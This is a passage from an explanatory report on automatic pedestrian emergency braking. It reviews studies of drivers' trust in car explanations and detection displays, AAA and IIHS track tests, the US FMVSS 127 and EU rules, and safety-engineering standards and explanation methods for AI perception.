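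Satisfaction with the explanation was 0.31 points higher in the emergency scene than in the following scene. But it did not depend on the type of message, so people were about as satisfied when the car gave no reason. The result is weak evidence that people want more information in an emergency, which is how Jin and colleagues interpret it. Their analysis also treats 810 ratings from 270 people as independent, which makes the difference between scenes look more certain than it is.

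Making drivers feel less at risk is desirable only if the risk is actually low. During ghost braking, a soothing voice could reassure a driver whose car has just stopped for no reason with traffic behind it. The words would also take longer to say.

### When the car gives the wrong reason

Detectors confuse one kind of object with another, and a language model can write a reason that had no influence on the braking. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how such mistakes affect people's opinion of an automated car. They made simulated videos of 27 situations, including a pedestrian who jumps into the road, and dropped three from the analysis because the car had driven imperfectly. Each of the 232 participants, whose average age was 23.6, watched nine situations as a passenger.

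Participants saw every situation three times, with the same driving but different explanations, which were shown on the dashboard and spoken by a computer voice. In one scene the car slowed for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the right action but the wrong reason, calling the pedestrian a cyclist. The worst version got both wrong, stating that the car was merging right for a cyclist while it was slowing for the pedestrian.

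The average ratings, on scales from 0 to 10, were as follows:

| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Participants also chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control. They chose to rely on it about 37 percent of the time when the explanation was accurate, 24 percent when the reason was wrong and 16 percent when the action was wrong as well.

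Participants disliked wrong explanations, and their confidence in the driving fell from 5.16 to 2.84 even though the driving had not changed. The researchers had not expected this fall. It was larger when the car announced an action that would have caused a crash if carried out. After the experiment, participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability, though the experiment had drawn their attention to the explanations.

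Kaufman and colleagues describe this as a crossover from the explanation to the driving, and suggest that separate indicators for the explanation and driving systems might help people tell them apart. Whether people should separate them depends on how the car produces its words. In a modular system that fills a template from the detector's output, "cyclist" means that the detector misclassified the pedestrian as a cyclist. A passenger who hears this has learned of a real perception error and is right to worry, even if the car stopped in time. When the words come from a separate caption network or a loosely connected reasoning trace, the mistake may have nothing to do with the braking, and the passenger would be wrong to judge the driving worse because of it. The passenger cannot tell which kind of system the car uses.

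The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Participants saw the same scene with right and wrong explanations, which made the mistakes easy to notice, but a driver would usually hear one message and have little time to examine it. Participants' general trust in automated vehicles also hardly changed during the experiment, although afterwards they felt less able to understand why such vehicles make their decisions.

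The experiment did not include a car that gave no reasons, so it cannot show whether a car that sometimes gives a wrong reason is worse than one that gives none. A carmaker deciding whether to add messages would need that comparison, and would also need to know how often the reason is wrong. For emergency braking, that depends partly on how common ghost braking is.

### After the car has stopped

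Once the danger has passed, the driver has time for a longer explanation. The "after" messages that Du and colleagues tested are poor evidence about such explanations, because they came within a second of the action, while the car was still driving. Du and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Körber and others, in which an automated car gave drivers the reason for a takeover request afterwards. The explanation did not significantly raise trust, but people felt they understood the system and its reasons better.

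*What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) reports two studies of explanations after crashes and near-crashes. Participants watched 30-second dashcam videos that they believed showed the view from an automated car, though people had been driving. In one recording, a driver turning into a car park fails to notice a pedestrian at the entrance and brakes sharply. The pedestrian backs away and falls.

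In the first study, 17 people could type questions to the "car", and a researcher secretly wrote the answers. The participants asked more than 300 questions, but few were about uneventful drives. They wanted to know what the car had noticed and what it could do in general, and some challenged its decisions. Many struggled to ask questions that covered the whole event.

The second study divided 83 people into four groups. After each video, one group received no explanation, one read a fixed text about what had happened, one could question a chatbot, and one received both the text and the chatbot. They then took a quiz about the event. The median scores were:

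| Explanation after the video | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Chatbot only | 58.3 |
| Fixed text only | 65.1 |
| Fixed text and chatbot | 65.1 |

The fixed text helped, and adding the chatbot did not significantly improve on it. The chatbot alone was not significantly better than having neither. This fits the first study, because people who do not know what they have missed find it hard to ask about it.

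However, the quiz favoured people who read the text explanation, because Molaei and colleagues took the correct answers from the same expert notes they had used to write it. These readers had already seen much of what the quiz asked. Their scores show that they absorbed the facts, but not whether they could predict what the car would do next time.

The experts had also watched the video and knew what had happened, whereas a braking system has only the data its sensors and software registered. After the Sentra's stop at dusk, an honest message would have had to say less, perhaps, "The car braked at 7:42 pm because the camera software classed an object ahead as a pedestrian. It may have been wrong." If the record showed that the radar had triggered the braking, the message would name the radar instead. The driver would still not know what the object was, but could give the dealer a time and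 a component to check.

A chatbot could then answer follow-up questions, if it kept to the record. Molaei and colleagues instructed theirs to reply "I don't know" when their notes did not contain the answer. A chatbot in a car would often have to give this reply, because the record of one event cannot show how likely the car is to do the same thing again. The driver would also have to wait until the car was parked to read the explanation, because reading it while stopped in the lane would increase the risk of being hit from behind.

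## Do drivers know which pedestrians the car can detect?

A braking message can cover only pedestrians the car has detected. For any other pedestrian ahead, the driver has to know beforehand whether the car is likely to react, which depends on the car, the light and the person's clothing.

### What there is to know

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, measured some of this on a closed track in California. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 models of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin that crossed its path at walking pace, timed so that a car that did nothing would hit it. At night the cars used low beams, and there was no street lighting. The mannequin wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers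 with reflective material, of the class that road workers and emergency crews often wear. AAA ran each combination five times and counted the collisions that the cars avoided:

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
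| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All, out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

At night, the cars avoided 60 percent of the collisions with a test pedestrian in ordinary clothes. In AAA's 2019 test, earlier versions of the same four models avoided none in 16 runs and never gave a warning. This large improvement matters because about 77 percent of pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2023 happened at night. The IIHS finding that pedestrian braking made no difference on unlit roads came from older cars and may no longer hold for the best new ones.

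However, an owner can learn little from an average. High-visibility clothing hardly changed the total number of collisions avoided at night, but the Accord's count fell from two to none and the Malibu's rose from one to three. When the mannequin wore high-visibility clothing, the Accord neither warned nor braked in any run and hit it at about 40 km/h every time.

Five runs is a small sample. The Accord had responded in three of the five night runs with ordinary clothes, and if clothing made no difference, all three responses would still fall among those five by chance about one time in 12. Tests of another Honda, described below, make the effect more likely to be real.

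Even an owner who knew these figures could not predict what the car would do in a single encounter. In five runs of the same night scenario, with the mannequin in ordinary clothes, the Accord stopped in time twice, slowed to 17.5 km/h before impact once, and did nothing twice. The confidence score for the mannequin may have been close to the threshold, so that tiny differences between runs changed the outcome.

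A car can also detect a pedestrian and still hit them. The Malibu warned and braked in four of the five night runs with ordinary clothes but still hit the mannequin in three of them, at 11 to 35 km/h. It began braking 7 to 9 m away, but a car needs about 10 m to stop from 40 km/h with the brakes and delay assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example.

The results also do not show what any of the cars would have done if the driver had ignored the warning. AAA's test drivers kept a steady foot on the accelerator until the car warned them, then released it within half a second and did nothing else. In daylight, with the mannequin in ordinary clothes, the Tesla warned the driver every time but never applied its emergency brakes. In three of the five runs, it avoided a collision only because an electric car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator. In the other two, it hit the mannequin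 at about 26 km/h.

### Conspicuous to whom?

IIHS ran similar tests at 25 mph with a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Zino (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, reports that the CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and the CX-5 in 88 percent, while the Forester avoided it in all but one. When the dummy wore reflective strips, neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed.

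David Kidd, who led the study, told Carrier Management (2025) that those strips, placed on the joints and limbs, let drivers quickly recognise the pattern of movement as a person's, but "probably confounded" the cars' sensors. The cause is not known.

One possible explanation is that the camera records a few bright bars, where reflective material sends headlamp light back towards the car, while the rest of the body stays dark. People recognise somebody walking from the way such bars move relative to one another, but a detector like SMIRK's examines one image at a time and cannot use the movement. Its training images may also include few people who look like a set of bars. Very bright strips might also make the camera shorten its exposure, which would darken the body further.

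In AAA's daytime runs, the Accord stopped every time for the same outfit, so the colour and cut of the clothes probably did not cause its failures at night. Reflected headlamp light is a more likely cause. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker must have had a different cause, because that simulation took place in clear daylight.

Public bodies still recommend reflective clothing. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) quotes such advice from New York's traffic safety committee, along with Kidd's view that governments should not change it. He is surely right, because a driver who notices a pedestrian early can brake without the car's help. But a driver who sees a road worker lit by the headlamps has good reason to assume the car has detected the worker too. In some cars that assumption is wrong, which matters when the driver looks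 away.

### What owners expect

People seem to have liked the idea of pedestrian braking before they were convinced that it worked. In 2013 the car-parts supplier Continental asked people in several countries about a system that brakes when a pedestrian or cyclist suddenly moves in front of the car. Colley, Bräuner and colleagues report in *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load* that respondents rated its convenience at about 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), but Germans rated its technical maturity at only about 3.1.

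Owners are not necessarily better informed. A 2018 University of Iowa survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety covered owners of cars with driver assistance. Nearly 40 percent of those with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not know the systems' limitations or confused the two systems. About one in six of all owners surveyed did not know whether their car had emergency braking.

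Carmakers describe the limits in their manuals, usually by listing conditions in which the system may not detect a pedestrian. Typical entries are darkness, bad weather, and a person who is crouching, partly hidden or carrying something large. Such a list protects the carmaker, but it does not show how often detection fails. "May not detect pedestrians at night" would be a fair warning for both the Camry, which stopped in all ten night runs, and the Accord, which stopped in two. Owners of either car would learn more from its results in AAA's table.

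In most cars, drivers learn little from the dashboard about which pedestrians the car can detect. A warning lamp typically lights up when the driver has switched the system off or when the car has found a fault, such as a blocked camera. The lamp doesn't light up when the system misses a pedestrian, because the software has no indication of the error.

### Braking that drivers cannot account for

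Owners can also learn from experience, but the only automatic braking many drivers ever feel may be a false alarm. How they interpret it shapes what they think the system can do.

The American complaints show that drivers commonly interpret ghost braking as a defect in the car. Of the 1,294 complaints about ghost braking in the Honda CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted 31 that alleged a crash and 50 that alleged an injury, so at least 19 complaints alleged an injury without a crash. In a separate investigation of the 2019–2022 Honda Insight and Passport, NHTSA recorded 412 reports known to Honda. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* adds that 106 owners had complained directly to the agency.

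In both investigations, Honda suggested that some customers may have had an "inadequate understanding" of the system, which implies that a driver who understood it adequately would have expected the braking. Honda could test this by showing owners video of the seconds before recorded events, mixed with uneventful driving, and asking them when the car would brake. If owners who had studied the manual predicted the braking no better than the others, failure to read it carefully would not explain the problem.

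Owners cannot tell from needless braking alone how reliably their car detects pedestrians. The cause could be a low threshold, which also reduces misses, or a poor detector, which may also miss many pedestrians. If the dealer just calls the braking normal, some owners might assume that a car so quick to brake will certainly stop for a real person, while others might decide the system is useless and switch it off.

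Complaints also leave out drivers who assume that the car braked for a pedestrian they had overlooked, because these drivers have no reason to write to a regulator. Some participants in the simulator study by Alyamani and colleagues wondered after false alarms whether they had missed somebody. On the road, such drivers might end up trusting the system more than they should.

### Showing what the car has detected

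A display that continuously shows which pedestrians the car has detected could teach drivers the system's limits before an emergency occurs. The simplest version draws small figures on a dashboard screen. A head-up display projects an image that appears beyond the windscreen. With augmented reality, each mark appears on or above the real pedestrian, so the driver doesn't have to match a drawing to the street. Some designs also show what the software predicts the pedestrian will do, such as cross the road or wait.

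The pedestrian figures on a dashboard screen can be hard to interpret. Colley and colleagues report that in 2020 Tesla's screen showed people on the street but not people at the kerb. A driver who saw no figure for somebody at the kerb could not tell whether the software had failed to detect that person or had detected them and left them off the screen. Another image in their paper shows a dog that the software displayed as a person.

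In their own experiment at Ulm University, Colley and colleagues tested displays that marked pedestrians according to their predicted intention. Fifteen people, mostly students, rode through a city in a self-driving car in a virtual-reality simulator. Each took five rides of five minutes, one without a display and four with different displays. The marks appeared on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard or as circles above the pedestrians' heads. The simpler version used one colour when the prediction was certain and another when it was not. The more detailed version also distinguished pedestrians expected to cross from those expected to stay on the pavement.

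Average trust was lowest without a display, at 3.86, and highest with the detailed marks above people's heads, at 5.33. Mental workload was also lowest with those marks, at 2.99 on a 20-point scale, compared with 5.51 for the simpler tablet display. One participant complained that with the tablet they had to search for each pedestrian in the real world, and sometimes didn't have time. In the final ranking, the simpler tablet display ranked no better than having no display.

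The displays made people's beliefs about what the car could detect more accurate. The simulated car detected every pedestrian within 35 m on all five rides, but participants rated its detection at only 4.13 out of 6 without a display, compared with 5.67 with the detailed marks above people's heads. Without a display, they also underestimated how far away the car could detect people. With the simpler tablet version, their estimates came close to the true distance.

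A real car would be a harder test than the simulation, which marked every pedestrian within range. Participants never met someone the car should have detected but hadn't, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have noticed a missing mark, or whether their trust would have risen as much if the car had been less reliable. Colley and colleagues recommend repeating the study with failures.

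Written explanations can also tell people what the car has detected, but more information does not always help. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) compared explanations with three levels of detail. They recruited 340 people online to watch videos of six situations in an automated car. In one, the car stopped abruptly and a pedestrian then crossed from behind a bus. The shortest explanation for this stop was "Running pedestrian detected". The next added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the longest also gave a 90 percent risk of hitting the pedestrian. Some groups only read the text, others also heard it, and a control group received no explanation.

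The researchers paused each video and asked what was in front of the car, what it meant and what might happen next. People given an explanation answered more questions correctly than the control group, but scores did not differ reliably between the three explanation lengths. Hearing the text as well as reading it improved scores slightly. The questions probably favoured people who received explanations, since someone who has just read "pedestrian detected" can answer that the road user ahead is a pedestrian without understanding the scene.

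Trust was highest with the middle version, and only that version raised trust significantly above the control group's level. It also took more mental effort than no explanation. People who only read the text were less satisfied with the longest version than with the other two, but adding a voice made the longest version more acceptable. This suggests that a display of pedestrians should show who is there and what they seem about to do, but leave out the calculated risk.

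Colley (2021) instead showed everything the car had recognised by colouring whole categories of object in the scene. In an online study with 32 people, the windscreen version improved awareness of the situation and reduced mental load. As in the Ulm experiment and the study by Avetisyan and colleagues, nobody was driving.

### The pedestrian without a mark

The main safety argument for these displays is that a missing mark warns the driver. If the car marks every pedestrian it has detected and one person has no mark, the driver knows not to rely on the car to brake for that person.

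But this works only for a driver who has already seen the pedestrian. A driver who overlooks a person in dark clothes will also overlook the missing mark above them. A driver who has seen the person can brake, and hardly needs to know whether the car has detected them. There is also little time, because at 50 km/h a car covers the 35 m detection range of the Ulm simulation in two and a half seconds.

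The argument is more convincing for weeks of driving than for a single encounter. A driver who notices on many evenings that the car marks hardly anyone on unlit streets may learn to expect little from it there. For this to work, the marks must come from the same detector that triggers the brakes, and the driver must know when the car leaves detected people unmarked. Even then, a mark would not guarantee that the car stops in time. A Malibu with such a display could have marked the mannequin in runs where it braked too late.

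One concern about these displays is that drivers will search only where marks appear. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness: failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. Wang, Wu and Chen (2022) tested for it in *Inattentional Blindness in Augmented Reality Head-Up Display-Assisted Driving*. Sixty people in three groups watched driving videos with different kinds of augmented-reality graphics and responded to critical events, including pedestrians crossing the road. They missed fewer pedestrians when the display marked them and more when it did not. In a second experiment, 20 people watched videos in which no pedestrians were marked, and they missed more of them when the workload was high.

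The position of the graphics also affects which unmarked hazards people miss. In *Inattentional blindness to unexpected hazard in augmented reality head-up display assisted driving* (2023), 30 people watched a video with unexpected pedestrians and motorcycles that the display did not mark. Near the edge of the view, they missed more of the hazards that briefly overlapped a graphic, but in the centre they missed more of those outside the graphics.

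Experience may protect some drivers from relying too much on warnings. *Differences in drivers' dependence on AR warning information in urban driving environments* (2025) reports a laboratory simulation in which 32 people saw three pedestrians run into the road. The display warned of two and failed at random for the other. The researchers compared how quickly participants noticed the unannounced pedestrian with how quickly an earlier group had done so without ever receiving warnings. In daytime scenes, novices depended on the warnings, while experienced drivers did not. At night, both groups stayed attentive and depended on them very little. This is somewhat reassuring, because the cars in AAA's tests also failed most often in darkness. But the participants knew they were in an experiment, and a tired driver on a familiar road may be less careful.

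The US Department of Transportation's *Include pedestrian collision warnings on in-vehicle heads-up displays to reduce reaction time* (2018) summarizes an experiment in which 16 people drove a real car in a car park and braked for real pedestrians crossing its path. They did so with no warning, with the word "BRAKE" on a head-up display, or with a virtual shadow that marked the pedestrian and grew as the car approached.

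With the shadow, drivers reacted sooner but braked for longer, so they took as long to stop as without a warning. When the pedestrian was 2.5 seconds away, drivers braked more gently with either the shadow or the word "BRAKE", but stopped no farther from the pedestrian. When the pedestrian was five seconds away, drivers stopped farther back with either display, but "BRAKE" also made them brake harder than they did without a warning, although they had plenty of time. A mark showing where the pedestrian is seems to help drivers adjust their response, while a bare command does not.

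The experiment supports marking pedestrians the car has detected. It did not include a display that marked some pedestrians and missed others, so it did not test whether a missing mark warns the driver or whether drivers stop looking for unmarked people.

The other experiment with a real car, reported in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025), tested a different kind of graphic. Twenty-four people followed another car at 35 mph on a closed test road in daylight and read aloud text messages of one to three lines from a head-up display. They also had to call out when the brake light of the car ahead came on, or when they saw a small grey target or a child-sized mannequin beside the road.

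The drivers completely missed 42 of the 576 events and responded late to 18. They missed or responded late to 5 of 144 events without a text message, 14 of 144 with one line of text, 19 with two lines and 22 with three. Eye-tracking glasses showed that in 33 of the missed events the driver had looked straight at the object, which was the brake light in 29 of those events. No driver completely missed the child.

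These figures show that a head-up display can make drivers miss something even when their eyes are on the road, but they do not show that pedestrian marks have this effect. The drivers were reading messages unrelated to driving, whereas a mark on a pedestrian draws attention to something the driver needs to see. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard suspect that drivers missed things partly because the text had no link to the road. However, their drivers knew what to look for, and an unexpected pedestrian would probably be easier to miss.

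Tests with a few drivers in a car park support the benefit of marking a detected pedestrian. The evidence that people overlook unmarked pedestrians comes from viewers of videos, who could pay more attention to the graphics than a driver can. It is still more direct than the evidence that a missing mark works as a warning, which none of these experiments measured. Carmakers therefore have better evidence for using marks to point out pedestrians drivers may have overlooked than for relying on drivers to notice a missing mark.

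## What do regulators and safety assessors require, and can explanations supply it?

Few drivers can work out which pedestrians their car will miss, so regulators set tests that the car has to pass. The American and European rules for pedestrian braking test the car's behavior in a few staged encounters, but they do not require the carmaker to show why the detector classified a shape as a person. Voluntary engineering standards address causes in more detail, and explanation methods might supply some of the evidence they call for.

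### Tests of the result

In 2021 Congress directed the Department of Transportation to make automatic emergency braking compulsory. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes the June 2023 proposal and the May 2024 final rule, known as FMVSS 127, that followed. The current text is in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

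In the pedestrian tests, a car drives towards a mannequin on a dry track. When the car warns or starts to brake, the test driver releases the accelerator but leaves the brake pedal alone. The car must give a warning and must not touch the mannequin. The tester can choose any speed in these ranges:

| Mannequin | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
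| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child crossing at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

In the dark, the car has to pass with low beams and again with high beams.

To avoid all contact, a car must sometimes brake for a pedestrian who is not yet in front of it and could still stop. With the brakes and delay assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example, a car at 60 km/h must start braking 1.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, an adult walking at 5 km/h towards the middle of the car's path is still 1.7 m from the middle, or about 0.8 m outside the path of a car 1.8 m wide. In the child test, if the parked cars stand as close as the standard permits, the child comes into view about 1.6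 seconds before impact. A car at 50 km/h must start braking 1.1 seconds before impact, so the software has about half a second to detect the child and predict a collision.

A carmaker could pass these tests with software that brakes for almost anything, so the standard also has two tests for false activation. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars 4.5 m apart in the other. The system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking in either test.

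These tests would probably not have detected the problem behind the Nissan Sentra's stop at dusk. Both are run in daylight, which the standard defines as at least 2,000 lux. It defines darkness as at most 0.2 lux, and much of dusk lies between the two. Both tests are also run at 80 km/h, while pedestrian braking only has to work below 73 km/h. A carmaker could switch off pedestrian braking above 73 km/h, and the car would pass both tests without using its pedestrian detector to control the brakes.

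The standard also requires little information for the driver. It sets the pitch and rhythm of the warning sound and requires a red crash symbol near the driver's line of sight, but the warning is the same for a pedestrian as for a vehicle. The only other required signal is the usual warning lamp for faults and blocked sensors. Ordinary drivers could no longer switch emergency braking off, apart from exceptions such as a towing mode, so an owner troubled by ghost braking would depend on the carmaker to fix it.

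### A deadline that may move

When NHTSA issued the rule, its deputy administrator, Sophie Shulman, said the technology was "now mature enough to require", Driving Vision News reported. Litigation and a regulatory freeze under the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure when the rule would apply and in what form, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

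On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

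Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She points out that the original rule gave the industry more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. She also finds it odd that the government is delaying this rule while speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

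The carmakers' voluntary commitment was much less demanding than the standard and did not cover pedestrians, so the 90 percent figure does not show that those cars could meet the standard. AAA's tests support NHTSA's concern about darkness. Even at 40 km/h, only one of the four cars, the Toyota Camry, avoided every collision at night. But trouble at high speed and in low light is a weak reason to postpone every test. In daylight the same cars avoided 18 of 20 collisions with a mannequin in ordinary clothes. NHTSA could keep the 2029 deadline for daylight tests at moderate speeds and give carmakers more time for the others.

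The request for data on false braking is more persuasive. A carmaker that has to avoid all contact at 60 km/h in the dark may lower the detector's threshold, and the two false-activation tests are too few to show how many needless stops that would cause.

### European rules

European authorities approve each type of car before it goes on sale. Pedestrian braking has been compulsory on all new cars in the European Union since July 2026, and UN Regulation 152 sets out how to test it. A dummy crosses the car's path at 5 km/h in daylight while the car approaches at between 20 and 60 km/h. The car must avoid the dummy at the lower speeds but may hit it at a reduced speed at the higher ones. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test equipment company 4activeSystems, lists a ban on contact, higher speeds and standardised warnings among the main differences in the American standard.

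Regulation 152 requires the manufacturer to give the engineers who carry out the approval documents that describe the electronic controls and how they respond to faults. These documents can show that the brakes depend on a detector's output, but not why the detector gave a particular image a low score.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act does not fill this gap. It requires high-risk systems to keep records and to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, but these requirements do not apply directly to safety components of type-approved vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, such as those on credit, but not of emergency braking. A driver in the EU therefore cannot use the Act to demand the reason for a ghost braking event,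 although a later vehicle rule could require carmakers to provide one.

### What the engineering standards add

Engineers who assess a braking system also work with standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken cable or a programming error, while ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. False braking in a Nissan that has stored no fault codes would usually fall under ISO 21448.

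ISO 21448 requires engineers to look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that could expose a weakness in the design. If the resulting risk is too high, they change the system. They then test it in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this approach to artificial intelligence. As Priyadershi and colleagues describe it, the document sets out a chain of causes in which a triggering condition exposes a fault or weakness in an AI component, the component makes an error, and the error can spread through the rest of the system. Safety analysis has to identify the errors, faults and weaknesses in that chain. An annex treats explainability as a property relevant to safety, and the document lists counterfactual analysis among the possible techniques.

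SMIRK's construction worker example shows what such a chain might look like. The triggering condition would be the work clothes, and the weakness would be the lack of similar clothes in the training images. The error would be the check for unfamiliar objects rejecting the worker, and the hazard would be the car not braking. Engineers can read the last steps in SMIRK's code, but nobody has shown that the clothes were the trigger.

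### Thirty-four pieces of evidence

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage procedure from the University of York. It calls for 34 pieces of evidence, including the safety requirements, a description of the roads and weather the system is meant for, the images, the trained network, the test results and a log of erroneous behaviour. Written arguments connect this evidence to the claim that the system is safe enough.

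All this was necessary for a system that handles one upright pedestrian on an empty country road in clear daylight. The team scripted 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with simple shapes, which produced about 185 gigabytes of data. Engineers who had not helped to build the detector ran the final tests on images that the developers had kept separate. The main results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar objects |
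|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of images, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives, so the safety case depends on the check that also rejected the construction worker.

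The last row is inconsistent. The written requirement is that 99 percent of five-image runs have no more than one miss, which allows 1 percent to fail, but the results use a limit of 3 percent. SMIRK's failure rate of 2.3 percent is within the 3 percent limit but exceeds the 1 percent limit. This may be a drafting error, but an assessor would have to ask which limit the team had agreed on. Anyone can find this problem by comparing two pages, without any explanation of the neural network.

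The evidence on children has a similar weakness. Borg and colleagues compared the whole image collection with Swedish accident statistics to show that it was balanced. Children make up 12.5 percent of the human figures in the collection, and people under 20 account for 12 percent of pedestrians killed. However, the team split the collection by figure and put the only child in the final test set. The detector was therefore trained on images of two men and one woman, and no children.

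None of the 34 pieces of evidence explains an individual detection, and Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK's networks do not actively explain their outputs. They tried to make the evidence easy to follow, for example by choosing a simple measure of accuracy over a more complex one. An assessor can therefore understand how the team tested the detector without understanding how the detector works.

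An explanation might still have improved the safety case. The published log of erroneous behaviour covers distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and unreliable checks at close range, but not the construction worker, although he accounted for most of the misses that the check added. Engineers could map where his image and the check's reconstruction of it differ most. If the differences were concentrated on the work clothes, they could change his clothes in the simulator and see whether the check accepted him.

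The system tests also covered only a small part of even this simple world. The variables the team chose for scenarios with pedestrians, such as speed, distance and crossing angle, allow 2,430 combinations, of which the team selected 25. The team aimed to include every pair of values at least once, such as a child with a fast car, but many combinations of three or more values never occurred. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios without a pedestrian, but the only objects in them were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, so this is weak evidence about ghost braking on a real street.

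### A ranking is not a chain of causes

In June 2026, Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA examined which explanation methods could supply the evidence that safety standards require. They drew on AMLAS and the three ISO documents to write 19 criteria, covering seven stages from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. They then judged whether six kinds of method could meet each criterion in principle. The reasoning rests on three levels of causal question distinguished by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

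- Association: do detectors miss people in dark clothes more often?
- Intervention: would they miss fewer people if everyone changed into light clothes?
- Counterfactual: would this detector have found this person last night if the person had worn a light coat?

The first two questions can have different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 25 percent of people at night and 5 percent by day, whatever they wear. If three quarters of the people in dark clothes appear at night, it misses 20 percent of them (0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 5). If only a quarter of the people in light clothes appear at night, it misses 10 percent of them. The detector misses people in dark clothes twice as often because more of them appear in poor light, so changing their clothes would make no difference.

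SHAP gives each input a share of the output, which produces a ranked list, such as brightness first, distance second and clothing third. The list does not show whether darkness lowered the detector's score directly or whether both were linked to something else. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP and Grad-CAM's heat maps at the level of association. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a chain from a triggering condition to a hazard, which even an improved ranked list cannot provide. SHAP was still the most common method in a review of 84 papers on explaining automated driving.

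A structural causal model does contain such chains. It represents quantities as points, joins them with arrows from cause to effect, and estimates how much each cause changes its effects. Priyadershi and colleagues found that it was the only method that failed none of the 19 criteria:

| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
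| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare methods at each stage, they gave two points for a satisfied criterion and one for a partly satisfied criterion:

gap = (best score of a causal method − best score of any other method) ÷ highest possible score

Priyadershi and colleagues treat a causal method as necessary at any stage where it outscores the best non-causal method by at least 30 percent of the maximum score. The gap was 62.5 percent for hazard identification and 50 percent for both incident investigation and data management. In hazard identification, which has four criteria and a maximum of 8 points, the structural causal model scored 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scored 3. Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages. For monitoring a car on the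 road, for example, a reasoning trace scored as well as the structural causal model.

These scores measure only the form of the output. A causal model meets the criterion for a directed chain even if all its arrows are wrong, and a ranking fails it even if accurate. The result also depends on how the standards are interpreted. Priyadershi and colleagues take "cause" in Pearl's strict sense and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They wrote the criteria and scored the methods themselves, and plan to have outside experts repeat the scoring.

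### When the causal model misses the cause
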